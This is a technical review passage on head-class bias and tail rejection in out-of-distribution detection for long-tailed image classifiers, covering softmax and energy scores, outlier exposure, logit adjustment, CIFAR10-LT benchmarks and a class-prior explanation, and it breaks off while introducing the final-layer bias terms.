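# Head-class bias in out-of-distribution detection: why outliers are assigned to frequent classes and what corrects it

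## Unfamiliar inputs and unevenly sized classes: the background

Head-class bias is the tendency of a classifier trained on classes of very unequal size to assign inputs that belong to none of its classes to the largest ones, often with enough confidence that a check for unfamiliar inputs accepts them. It usually comes with an opposite error, tail rejection, in which the same check rejects genuine members of the smallest classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) attributes to these two errors the fact that detectors that work well on evenly sized classes fail on unevenly sized ones. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) still starts from the same confusion between outliers and head or tail classes.

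Both errors arise in out-of-distribution detection. An ordinary classifier can only assign an input to one of its training classes, so a network trained on animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number as one or the other. Out-of-distribution detection adds a way to reject such inputs. In this literature, an outlier is an input that belongs to none of the training classes, and a familiar input belongs to one of them. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two goals, which are to distinguish outliers from familiar inputs and to classify the familiar ones accurately. A method can do well on one and badly on the other, so papers in this area report both.

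The detector gives each input $x$ a familiarity score $S(x)$. If $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the input and reports the classifier's top class; otherwise it rejects the input as an outlier. Practitioners normally set the threshold using familiar data alone, for instance so that 95% of it passes, because they don't know beforehand what the outliers will look like.

### Scores of familiarity

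Most scores start from the logits, the raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ that a network gives its $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

If three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), here 0.936. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that a softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. This happens because the exponential in the softmax turns a small lead in the logits into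 a large lead in the probabilities. MSP works as a detector only because familiar inputs tend to get even higher values.

It also discards something. Subtract 3 from every logit in the example, giving 1, −2 and −3, and the probabilities do not change at all, although the network has produced much weaker evidence for every class. The energy score keeps this information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

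$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ is usually 1. Familiar inputs have low energy, so the familiarity score is $-E(x)$. For the logits 4, 1, 0 it is $\log 58.3 \approx 4.07$; for the shifted logits it is 1.07. The two scores are linked by an identity, $\log \text{MSP} = f_{\max}(x) + E(x)$. MSP therefore depends only on how far the top logit stands above the rest.

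In a real example from the same paper, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, assigned an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a house number, so MSP barely separated them. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six sets of outliers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the average share of outliers accepted fell from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy. But the chance that a familiar image outscores an outlier rose only from 90.90% to 91.88% on average, and it fell on two of the six sets. *TriScore* (2026) also points out that some classes receive systematically larger logits regardless of the evidence in a particular image. The energy score keeps the absolute size of the logits, so it can include this unwanted offset.

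A third family of scores ignores the logits and works with features, the vector $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its final layer. Each class gets a prototype $\mu_c$, a single vector that stands for it, in the simplest case the mean of its training features. The score is the negative distance to the nearest one:

$$S(x) = -\min_c \lVert h(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

Suppose features have two dimensions and the prototypes of two classes lie at (0, 0) and (6, 0). An input at (1, 1) is 1.41 from the first prototype and scores −1.41. An input at (3, 4) is 5 from both, so it scores −5, and a threshold of −2 rejects it. Variants differ in how they measure distance and in whether the prototypes are means or learned vectors. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, takes the spread of the features into account. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists it among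 the early feature-based scores. Open Long-Tail Recognition is an approach of this kind that models prototypes for the tail classes and rejects inputs that deviate from them. *MARVEL* (2026), a method for medical images, names it as an early step towards detection with uneven classes.

### Long-tailed training sets

A training set is long-tailed when a few classes, called head classes, hold most of the examples and many others, called tail classes, hold few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, and the class prior $\pi_c$ is the share of examples that belong to class $c$. Datasets collected in the field can be extremely uneven. In the snake photographs used in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), the most common species has 6,472 images and the rarest has 5, a ratio of nearly 1,300.

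Research on head-class bias mostly uses artificially imbalanced datasets. The standard one, CIFAR10-LT, is made by removing training images from CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 in each of its ten classes. At the usual imbalance ratio of 100, class $i$ keeps about $5000 \times 100^{-i/9}$ images, where the classes are numbered from 0 to 9 in alphabetical order. Each class is therefore about 1.67 times as large as the next.

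| Class | Training images | Class prior | Log prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 5,000 | 40.3% | −0.91 |
| automobile | 2,997 | 24.2% | −1.42 |
| bird | 1,796 | 14.5% | −1.93 |
| cat | 1,077 | 8.7% | −2.44 |
| deer | 645 | 5.2% | −2.96 |
| dog | 387 | 3.1% | −3.47 |
| frog | 232 | 1.9% | −3.98 |
| horse | 139 | 1.1% | −4.49 |
| ship | 83 | 0.7% | −5.01 |
| truck | 50 | 0.4% | −5.51 |

About 12,406 of the original 50,000 images remain. Airplanes make up 40.3% of them and trucks 0.4%, while the first three classes account for almost 79%. The test set still has 1,000 images per class, so the classifier is tested on as many trucks as airplanes despite being trained on very few trucks.

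CIFAR100-LT is built the same way from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 images each. At ratio 100, the largest class keeps all 500 images and the smallest keeps 5, for a total of just under 11,000. ImageNet-LT is a larger dataset, a long-tailed sample from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, whose photographs have much higher resolution. Its test set is the ImageNet validation set, which has the same number of images in each class. Most papers train a ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on the two CIFAR sets and the larger ResNet50 on ImageNet-LT.

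These constructions are convenient because the full CIFAR sets provide a balanced control on the same kind of images. They are also tidier than most real data, because which classes are rare depends on alphabetical order. A species or disease may be rare for reasons that also make it look unusual or more likely to be mislabeled, and results on CIFAR10-LT do not establish how well a correction would work in those cases.

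For test outliers, work on the CIFAR sets uses the semantically coherent out-of-distribution benchmark (SC-OOD), which Yang and colleagues published in 2021. Earlier outlier sets contained many images of classes the classifier already knew, such as street scenes with cars when it had been trained on automobiles, so Yang and colleagues sorted the images by what they show. SC-OOD has six sets: Textures (close-ups of surfaces), SVHN (house numbers), LSUN and Places365 (both mainly scenes), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects), and whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the classifier did not train on. The sets are not equally hard. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) treats SVHN as far from the CIFAR-10 classes and CIFAR-100 as near to them. CIFAR-100 has a class of pickup trucks, for example, which resemble the automobiles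 and trucks in CIFAR-10. ImageNet-LT has a single outlier set, ImageNet-1k-OOD, for which Wang and colleagues drew 50,000 images from 1,000 other classes.

### Auxiliary outliers and outlier exposure

The test outliers have to stay out of training, or the test would be a poor measure of how a model handles unforeseen inputs. Other outliers are easy to collect, however, and many methods train on them. These auxiliary outliers are images from a different source than the test outliers, chosen to fall outside the familiar classes. For CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT, the usual source is 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For ImageNet-LT, it is ImageNet-Extra, which has 517,711 images from 500 classes that appear neither in the training set nor among the test outliers.

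The basic way to use them is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of the correct class $y$ rises. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes and the network's output on an auxiliary outlier. It is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes that minimum is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, while an output of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 4.15. Training therefore pushes the output on outliers towards the uniform distribution,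 which lowers their MSP. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

The effect was large on the original CIFAR-10. At a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the share of familiar images wrongly rejected fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The benefit also extended to outliers unlike the auxiliary ones. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at detecting emojis as outliers. But the original CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size, so the experiment could not show how a uniform target affects a network trained on unequal classes, such as when 40% of the training images are airplanes.

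### Logit adjustment

The standard remedy for imbalance in ordinary classification is logit adjustment, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) set out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a network learns for class $y$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,\pi_y$, or how well the image fits the class times how common the class was in training. Dividing by $\pi_y$ gives what the network would output, up to normalization, if all classes were equally common. On the scale of logits this division becomes subtraction, so the method predicts the class with the largest $f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y$, where $\tau$ sets the strength and is 1 in the plain derivation. If a CIFAR10-LT classifier gives an image a logit of 5 for airplane and 3 for truck, the adjusted values are 5.91 and 8.51, and the prediction changes from airplane to truck. The alternative is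 to add $\tau \log \pi_y$ to the logits inside the training loss, which makes the network learn larger logits for rare classes to compensate, and to use the logits unadjusted at test time. The subtraction is exact only if the network's probabilities match the class frequencies in the training distribution, a condition that *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption and that overconfident networks violate. The derivation also assumes that the image belongs to one of the $K$ classes, so it gives no guidance on outliers.

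### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two detection measures that recur throughout this literature. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen outlier. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on which group counts as positive. On CIFAR10-LT, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 95% for outlier exposure when the outliers were house numbers from SVHN, and about 83% when they were images from CIFAR-100.

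FPR95 is the false positive rate at one strict threshold, where the true positive rate is 95%, and it depends heavily on which group counts as positive. Liu and colleagues, in their work on the energy score, count familiar inputs as positive, as do Miao and colleagues. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of outliers that are also accepted. Hendrycks and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, count outliers as positive. They set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and report the share of familiar inputs that are also rejected. Lower is better under both conventions, but results under one can't be compared directly with results under the other.

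A small example shows how much the two definitions of FPR95 can differ. Of 20 familiar inputs, 15 score 0.9, four score 0.5 and one scores 0.1. Of 20 outliers, one scores 0.95, nine score 0.6 and ten score 0.3. The AUROC is 81%, since the familiar input scores higher in 325 of the 400 possible pairs. Accepting 19 of the 20 familiar inputs requires a threshold just below 0.5, which also accepts ten outliers, giving an FPR95 of 50%. Rejecting 19 of the 20 outliers requires a threshold just above 0.6, which also rejects five familiar inputs, giving an FPR95 of 25%. Some published tables mix the two kinds of figure in one column, so readers need to check which definition was used before comparing results.

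Both measures also pool the familiar classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images rejects 500, and FPR95 would be the same whether those 500 were spread evenly over the ten classes or made up half of the truck images.

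## The two errors: outliers accepted as frequent classes, rare classes rejected as outliers

To find either error, one has to count mistakes class by class, and the two errors call for different counts. A familiar image has a true class $y$, so researchers can sort wrongly rejected images by it. An outlier has no true class among the $K$, so they sort accepted outliers by the label that the network assigned, $\hat c(x)$, which is the class with the largest logit. Let $H$ be the set of head classes, $T$ the set of tail classes and $t$ the detector's threshold. The two error rates are

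$$b_H(t) = P\big(\hat c(x) \in H \text{ and } S(x) > t \,\big|\, x \text{ is an outlier}\big)$$

$$r_T(t) = P\big(S(x) \le t \,\big|\, y \in T\big)$$

The first error rate is the share of outliers that the system accepts as members of a head class. The second is the share of tail-class images that it rejects as outliers.

Both measures need a baseline. Any useful threshold rejects some familiar images, so tail rejection is measured by the gap between $r_T(t)$ and the same rate for head classes, $r_H(t)$. Some outliers, such as the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, resemble a head class, so head-class bias is measured by how far $b_H(t)$ exceeds its value for a network trained on equally sized classes.

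### Label, confidence and acceptance

Discussions of head-class bias often conflate an outlier's label, the confidence of that label and whether the outlier passes the threshold. Suppose a network has three classes, the first of which is airplane, and receives three outliers. The first outlier has logits of 0.1, 0 and 0. It is labeled airplane with an MSP of only 0.36, so an MSP detector would reject it and no user would see the label. The second and third have the two sets of logits from the earlier comparison of MSP with energy, so both are labeled airplane with an MSP of 0.94. An energy detector that accepts negative energies above 2 would accept the second outlier, at 4.07, and reject the third, at 1.07. All three outliers are labeled airplane, two of them with high confidence, but the energy detector wrongly accepts only one.

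The classes assigned to rejected outliers carry little information. In 2024 work on imbalanced data, Liu and colleagues took the outliers that three detectors had correctly rejected on CIFAR10-LT and averaged the network's confidence for each assigned class. With plain outlier exposure, the averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.16, barely above the 0.10 of a uniform output, with no trend from large classes to small ones. With an energy-based detector, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 and were slightly higher for the smaller classes. The low confidence is partly a result of selection, since the detectors rejected these images for their low scores. But selection does not account for the lack of a trend across classes, which suggests that class imbalance matters mainly for the outliers that detectors accept.

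A correction can also change an outlier's label without changing whether the detector accepts it. In the earlier example with logits of 5 and 3, logit adjustment changed the label from airplane to truck. If the detector still computes its score from the raw logits, it accepts the same outliers as before, even though the count of head-class labels among them improves.

Computing the score from the adjusted logits creates a different problem. Suppose outlier exposure has worked perfectly on an outlier, so that all ten CIFAR10-LT classes get equal logits and the MSP is 0.10. Subtracting the log priors makes each class's probability inversely proportional to its frequency. Truck, the rarest class, now has a probability of 40.3%, the same as airplane's share of the training set, so the model classifies the outlier as a truck with moderate confidence. Accepting outliers as tail classes is also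 an error, although it falls outside the definition of head-class bias. *MARVEL* describes both kinds of confusion in medical images, with rare classes mistaken for outliers and outliers mistaken for rare classes.

Tail rejection is also distinct from ordinary misclassification. If a network labels a truck as an automobile with high confidence, the truck passes the threshold and does not count towards $r_T(t)$, but the user still gets the wrong answer. Such errors are common. With plain outlier exposure, Miao and colleagues measured tail-class accuracy of 55.91% on CIFAR10-LT and 12.59% on CIFAR100-LT. Even if a detector accepted every tail image in CIFAR100-LT, the system would still mislabel about seven in eight of them.

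### The 2022 benchmark

Wang and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how class imbalance affects existing detectors. They trained each of six detectors twice, once on the full CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR10-LT, and averaged the results over the six SC-OOD sets. All six detectors had a lower AUROC when trained on CIFAR10-LT, by 4.0 to 13.6 points. The table shows four of them: MSP on an ordinary classifier, outlier exposure, a variant that raises the energy of auxiliary outliers, and NTOM, which assigns auxiliary outliers to one extra class and picks the most informative ones in each training epoch. The rejection figures use the threshold that detects 95% of outliers.

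| Detector | AUROC, balanced → long-tailed | Familiar images rejected | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.86 → 72.28 | 52.52% → 66.07% | 93.45% → 72.34% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.68 → 89.92 | 14.59% → 34.80% | 92.81% → 73.30% |
| Energy variant | 96.59 → 89.31 | 14.80% → 40.88% | 93.07% → 74.68% |
| NTOM | 96.92 → 92.89 | 14.95% → 29.03% | 91.44% → 66.41% |

With outlier exposure, AUROC fell by less than 7 points, but the detector rejected about 3,480 of the 10,000 familiar test images instead of 1,460.

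CIFAR10-LT is also only a quarter the size of CIFAR-10, so this comparison does not separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having less data. A balanced set of about 1,240 images per class would have done so. Some indirect evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained outlier exposure at imbalance ratios of both 100 and 50. By the usual construction, the milder ratio gives about 14,000 images, only 13% more, yet AUROC rose from 89.77 to 93.13, which closes about half of the gap to the balanced result. Total size is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop. But the smallest class also doubles, from 50 images to 100, so it is unclear from these results whether the problem is that a class is small relative to the others or that it has too few images to learn from.

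Wang and colleagues then tried the obvious repair, which is to combine outlier exposure with an existing remedy for imbalance. They tested three:

- Re-weighting multiplies the training loss of each class by a factor that is larger for rare classes.
- Weight normalisation, or τ-norm, rescales the final-layer weight vectors of the classes, which tend to be longer for frequent ones.
- Logit adjustment offsets the logits by the log priors.

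On CIFAR10-LT, the three remedies had AUROCs of 89.34, 89.58 and 89.46, all slightly below the 89.92 of outlier exposure alone. On CIFAR100-LT, they had 72.07, 72.71 and 72.56, against 72.62. Differences this small suggest no effect rather than harm, particularly since weight normalisation cut the rejection rate on CIFAR10-LT by one point. Logit adjustment raised classification accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 39.33% to 42.06%, but these remedies only change how familiar images are distributed among the familiar classes.

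### Two accounts of what goes wrong

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues plotted the features of a network trained with outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, using 100 test images from each class and 100 outliers. Head classes such as airplanes, automobiles and birds were well separated from the outliers, but tail classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with them. When the network was trained on the balanced set instead, the outliers were separate from all ten classes. They attribute the overlap to the shortage of tail images in training. Because the network is trained on so few, it has low confidence on them, much as it does on outliers. If they are right, the head classes need no correction, and a method should concentrate on separating tail classes from outliers, as their contrastive method does.

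Miao and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, objected that this covers only half of the problem. Miao and colleagues plotted a network's mean confidence in assigning six sets of outliers to each familiar class, and found it much higher for head classes. Unlike Wang's network, theirs had an extra class for outliers. Mean confidence also does not measure how many outliers pass a given threshold.

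Liu and colleagues counted both kinds of error by class. They scored all the familiar and outlying test images and set the threshold so that the detector rejected 95% of the outliers. They then sorted the wrongly rejected familiar images by true class and the wrongly accepted outliers by assigned class. For outlier exposure, an energy-based detector and Wang and colleagues' method, most of the rejected familiar images came from tail classes and most of the accepted outliers were assigned to head classes. A similar tally for Wang and colleagues' method on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT showed the same pattern.

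The threshold in this procedure fixes the share of accepted outliers at 5%, so a better detector can't reduce that share and can only change which labels those outliers get. The counts also cover only networks trained on imbalanced data, so they don't show how many of the accepted outliers would have received the same label from a network trained on balanced data because of what they depict.

The two accounts seem to conflict, because if airplanes are well separated from outliers, outliers should not often be accepted as airplanes. Miao and colleagues tested each group of classes against the outliers separately, and their results help reconcile the two. The table gives their results for plain outlier exposure, averaged over the six SC-OOD sets. The last column is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the images in that group alone.

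| Training set | Familiar images tested | AUROC against outliers | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | head classes | 95.97 | 20.57% |
| CIFAR10-LT | tail classes | 82.60 | 72.10% |
| CIFAR100-LT | head classes | 84.42 | 70.17% |
| CIFAR100-LT | tail classes | 64.08 | 92.48% |

On CIFAR10-LT these results support Wang and colleagues. A random head-class image outscores a random outlier 96% of the time, close to what outlier exposure achieves after balanced training, but a random tail-class image does so only 83% of the time. The gap is not visible in the pooled AUROC, which averages over all familiar images. The mean of 95.97 and 82.60 is 89.3, close to Miao and colleagues' pooled result of 89.76. On CIFAR100-LT, tail images are not far from the 50% expected from random guessing, but even head images score below the outlier in about 16% of pairs, so it is harder to conclude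 that detection works well for head classes there.

These results are consistent with the error counts. The AUROC for head classes compares outliers with genuine head-class images, whereas the error counts group outliers by the label the model assigns them. An outlier can score below nearly every real airplane and still be accepted as one if airplane is its top class and the threshold is low enough.

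### One threshold for head and tail

The detector normally uses the same threshold for every input, so how low it has to be depends on the tail classes. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 head-class images, 1,000 tail-class images and 1,000 outliers, the detector can use a strict threshold or a looser one.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Head images accepted | 980 (98%) | 998 (99.8%) |
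| Tail images accepted | 760 (76%) | 902 (90.2%) |
| All familiar images accepted | 1,740 (87%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Outliers accepted | 150 (15%) | 450 (45%) |
| of which labelled as a head class | 130 | 360 |

At the strict threshold, the head images are well separated from the outliers, as in Wang and colleagues' plot. But only 87% of familiar images pass, below the usual requirement of 95%. Nearly all the rejected familiar images belong to tail classes, and the operator has to loosen the threshold to accept more of them. Doing so recovers 142 tail images and 18 head images, but it also admits another 300 outliers, 230 of which the detector assigns to head classes. Of the 100 familiar images still rejected, 98 are from the tail. Both accounts are true of this detector. The overlap between tail images and outliers forces the operator to loosen the threshold, and most of the outliers this admits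 are assigned to head classes.

The measured trade-off for outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT is steeper than the invented one. Wang and colleagues found that a threshold that accepted 5% of outliers accepted only about 65% of familiar images. Miao and colleagues found that a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 53.19% of outliers.

The example also shows two ways to reduce the error. First, better training could raise the scores of tail images. If 92% of them passed the strict threshold, 95% of all familiar images would pass, and the detector would accept only 15% of outliers even with their scores unchanged. Second, training could lower the scores of outliers labelled as head classes. Halving the number of these accepted at the looser threshold, from 360 to 180, would cut the share of all outliers accepted from 45% to 27%, but no more tail images would be accepted. The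 practical disagreement between Wang and colleagues and the later papers is over whether the first way is enough. With these invented numbers it reduces the error more, but 130 outliers would still be accepted as head classes at the strict threshold.

### Rare diseases treated as outliers

The definitions depend on a list of familiar classes, and in medicine, drawing up that list means deciding how to treat rare classes. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) worked with 14,427 cases of skin disease photographed at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as familiar and the other 199, some with a single case, as outliers. They reasoned that a network can't learn to diagnose a condition from a handful of cases and should instead abstain and refer the patient to a clinician.

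This system is correct to reject a rare disease because the disease is not on its list of possible diagnoses. If the designers had listed the disease, rejecting the same photograph would count as tail rejection. The cutoff is 100 cases, so a condition with 99 is left off the list. A rejection is therefore a tail rejection only if the disease is both rare and on the list.

The training procedure also makes it less clear what counts as an outlier. Roy and colleagues split the 199 rare conditions into three disjoint groups and used one of them, with 68 conditions and 1,111 cases, in training. The network had 94 outputs, one for each familiar condition and one for each of these 68. The loss was the cross-entropy over all 94 outputs plus a small multiple of a second cross-entropy for the two-way choice between familiar and outlying. The probability of "outlying" was the sum over the 68 rare outputs,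 which was also the detection score at test time. The network therefore learned these conditions as classes, although it would never report one as a diagnosis. It is most sensible to treat a familiar class as one the system may give as an answer. The 68 conditions are then auxiliary outliers, unusual in that they come from the same clinics as the test outliers, while the 65 conditions in the test set are full outliers because the network never saw them.

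MSP reached an AUROC of 72.1, and outlier exposure raised it only to 72.9, whereas on CIFAR10-LT the two differed by almost 18 points. Using a single extra class for all the rare conditions gave 75.6, using a separate output for each of the 68 conditions gave 78.3, and using the full loss gave 79.4. The variety of auxiliary outliers seems to matter. The full method scored 73.1 with 17 rare conditions in training and improved with each addition up to 68, although the number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111. The outliers are all photographs of skin disease taken in the same way as the familiar ones. This accounts for much of the difficulty of detecting them, and it also limits what the result covers. *MARVEL* criticises the approach for reducing outlier detection to the recognition of new classes, when a clinic would also receive corrupted images and images of unrelated subjects.

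Wang and colleagues distinguish this work from their own because it treats every tail class as an outlier, while they treat both head and tail classes as familiar. The two settings differ less than that suggests, since the 26 familiar conditions also vary in size. Roy and colleagues cite this as one reason a detector based on Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP, at 68.1, because some familiar conditions had too few cases to estimate their spread reliably. The system can reject a familiar condition with just over 100 cases as an outlier, and it can mistake an unseen disease for a common one such as eczema. The published AUROCs pool all 26 conditions, so they do not show how often either error happened.

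## How class frequency enters a classifier's confidence

The usual explanation of head-class bias is an argument from Bayes' rule:

1. A network trained with cross-entropy estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the image, which is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,\pi_y$.
2. Its logits therefore contain the log class prior, $\log \pi_y$.
3. Many outliers give little evidence for any one class.
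4. For those outliers, the prior decides the label.

The argument makes exact predictions for CIFAR10-LT, which helps to show where it holds and where it fails.

### From class counts to probabilities

The average cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output for an image matches the true class frequencies among training images like it. Writing that output with Bayes' rule and taking logarithms gives

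$$f_y(x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every class. The softmax cancels $c(x)$, so training with cross-entropy leaves it free. Subtracting the logits of two classes $a$ and $b$ removes it as well:

$$f_a(x) - f_b(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)} + \log \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}$$

The first term is the evidence in the image. The second gives frequent classes an advantage that does not depend on the image, and logit adjustment subtracts this term.

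In CIFAR10-LT, airplane images outnumber truck images 100 to 1, so the log prior for airplane is higher than that for truck by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. An image must be more than 100 times as likely under the truck class as under the airplane class for truck to get the higher score. The log prior drops by about 0.51 from each class to the next smaller one.

If an input is equally likely under all ten classes, the evidence terms cancel and the predicted probabilities equal the priors. Airplane gets 40.3% and truck 0.4%, whereas balanced training would give both 10%. The network would label every such input an airplane, but many thresholds would reject it because an MSP of 0.403 is low. A lack of evidence therefore explains why an outlier gets a head-class label much better than it explains why a detector accepts the outlier as in-distribution.

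A little evidence changes this. The table shows the probability of a class when an image is a given number of times as likely under that class as under each of the other nine.

| Likelihood ratio | Any class, balanced training | Airplane, CIFAR10-LT | Truck, CIFAR10-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 87.1% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 80.2% |

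An outlier that weakly resembles an airplane, with a ratio of 10, gets an MSP of 0.87. A real truck with ten times as much evidence for its class gets 0.29, with truck and airplane equally probable. An MSP threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept the outlier and reject the truck. With balanced training, the same threshold would do the reverse. In this idealised network, the prior alone produces both head-class bias and tail rejection.

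### How much evidence outliers carry

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, turned the last two steps of the argument into a theorem. They assume that the appearance of an outlier is statistically independent of the familiar classes, so the probability of each familiar class given an outlier is that class's prior. Their examples are a car classifier that receives handwritten digits and a digit classifier that receives pictures of clothes in the same style. They conclude from the theorem that the softmax output on any outlier should equal the class prior. Liu and colleagues cite this work for their premise that outliers tend to get higher probabilities for head classes, so the two papers are not independent support for it.

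Independence alone does not justify the conclusion about the softmax, because a network learns its probabilities from familiar images and applies them to whatever features an input has. A wing-shaped cloud can raise the airplane logit even though the cloud has nothing to do with airplanes.

One of Jiang and colleagues' own results shows how far real outputs are from the prior. They modified MSP by subtracting each class's prior from its probability before taking the maximum. If the output on every outlier equalled the prior, this score would be zero for outliers and positive for almost any familiar image, and AUROC would be close to 100%. On a strongly imbalanced subset of ImageNet, it was 60.71%, against 60.03% for ordinary MSP. The prior may still describe the average output, but individual outliers clearly carry evidence, or at least features that the network uses as evidence.

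The effect is clearest for near outliers. Suppose a CIFAR-100 image of a pickup truck fits CIFAR-10's automobile and truck classes equally well and the other eight classes hardly at all. A network trained on balanced classes would give automobile and truck about 50% each, and an MSP detector might well reject the image. In CIFAR10-LT, which has 2,997 automobiles and 50 trucks, the same evidence gives automobile 98.4%. The image provides strong evidence against eight classes, but the prior determines which of the other two becomes the label and nearly doubles the MSP.

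The argument holds even if outliers carry some evidence about class, as long as that evidence leaves a head class and its rivals roughly tied. The prior can then turn an ambiguous image into a confident prediction. If the pickup resembled trucks 1,000 times more than any other class, the network would label it a truck with 80% confidence despite the prior. The argument also fits the error counts by Liu and colleagues, in which most but not all of the accepted outliers had head-class labels.

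### Probabilities far from the training data

The first step of the argument is also open to doubt. It relies on the same calibration assumption as logit adjustment, and cross-entropy can enforce calibration only where there are training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier is a counterexample. Its classes were roughly equal in size and random noise contains no information about which digit to choose, so by the Bayesian argument its top probability on noise should be near 10%, but the average was 91%.

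By contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts towards a constant value. This value is close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which under cross-entropy is the class prior. They tested this on eight image and text datasets, training a small separate model to distinguish each shifted test set from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant. They suggest that the features of unfamiliar inputs shrink in the later layers, which leaves the bias terms to determine the output.

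If the same drift occurs on CIFAR10-LT, the outputs for far outliers should be near 40.3% for airplane, 24.2% for automobile and so on, but CIFAR10-LT was not among the eight datasets. Ordinary CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size, so a drift towards its prior looks the same as a drift towards maximum uncertainty.

A second type of network in the same work helps to tell these apart. It predicted a reward for each action on CIFAR-10: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As Kang, Setlur and colleagues added more noise to pictures of automobiles, the predictions approached those unequal values. This suggests that the drift follows the averages in the training data, as the class-prior argument requires.

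The inputs in these experiments were mostly altered versions of known classes, such as noisy photographs or sketches, so the results may not carry over to new classes. One of the exceptions was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. As the researchers added impulse noise, its predictions moved away from the constant, toward higher ages. The researchers suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An image from a new class could mislead a network in the same way.

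Having few training images causes another problem for tail classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that the log-prior correction assumes that $P(x \mid y)$ is the same in training and testing. With only 50 training trucks, many test trucks will look unlike any of them, and the network may underestimate how well they fit the class. A truck's total disadvantage can then exceed 4.6, and subtracting the log prior won't remove all of it. When Wang and colleagues added logit adjustment to outlier exposure, accuracy on CIFAR10-LT rose by only 0.6 points. That closed little of the gap to training on the full CIFAR-10, although the full set also has four times as many images.

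Outlier exposure complicates the prediction further, because it trains the network to assign every class a probability of 10% on auxiliary outliers, whatever the class prior. This may be why Liu and colleagues found nearly uniform outputs on the outliers that such a network rejected. The class prior is a more plausible explanation for the network's outputs on outliers where training failed to make them nearly uniform.

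### Bias terms and weight norms

The equations so far describe the logits but not where a trained network stores the effect of class frequency. Its final layer computes

$$f_y(x) = w_y \cdot h(x) + b_y$$

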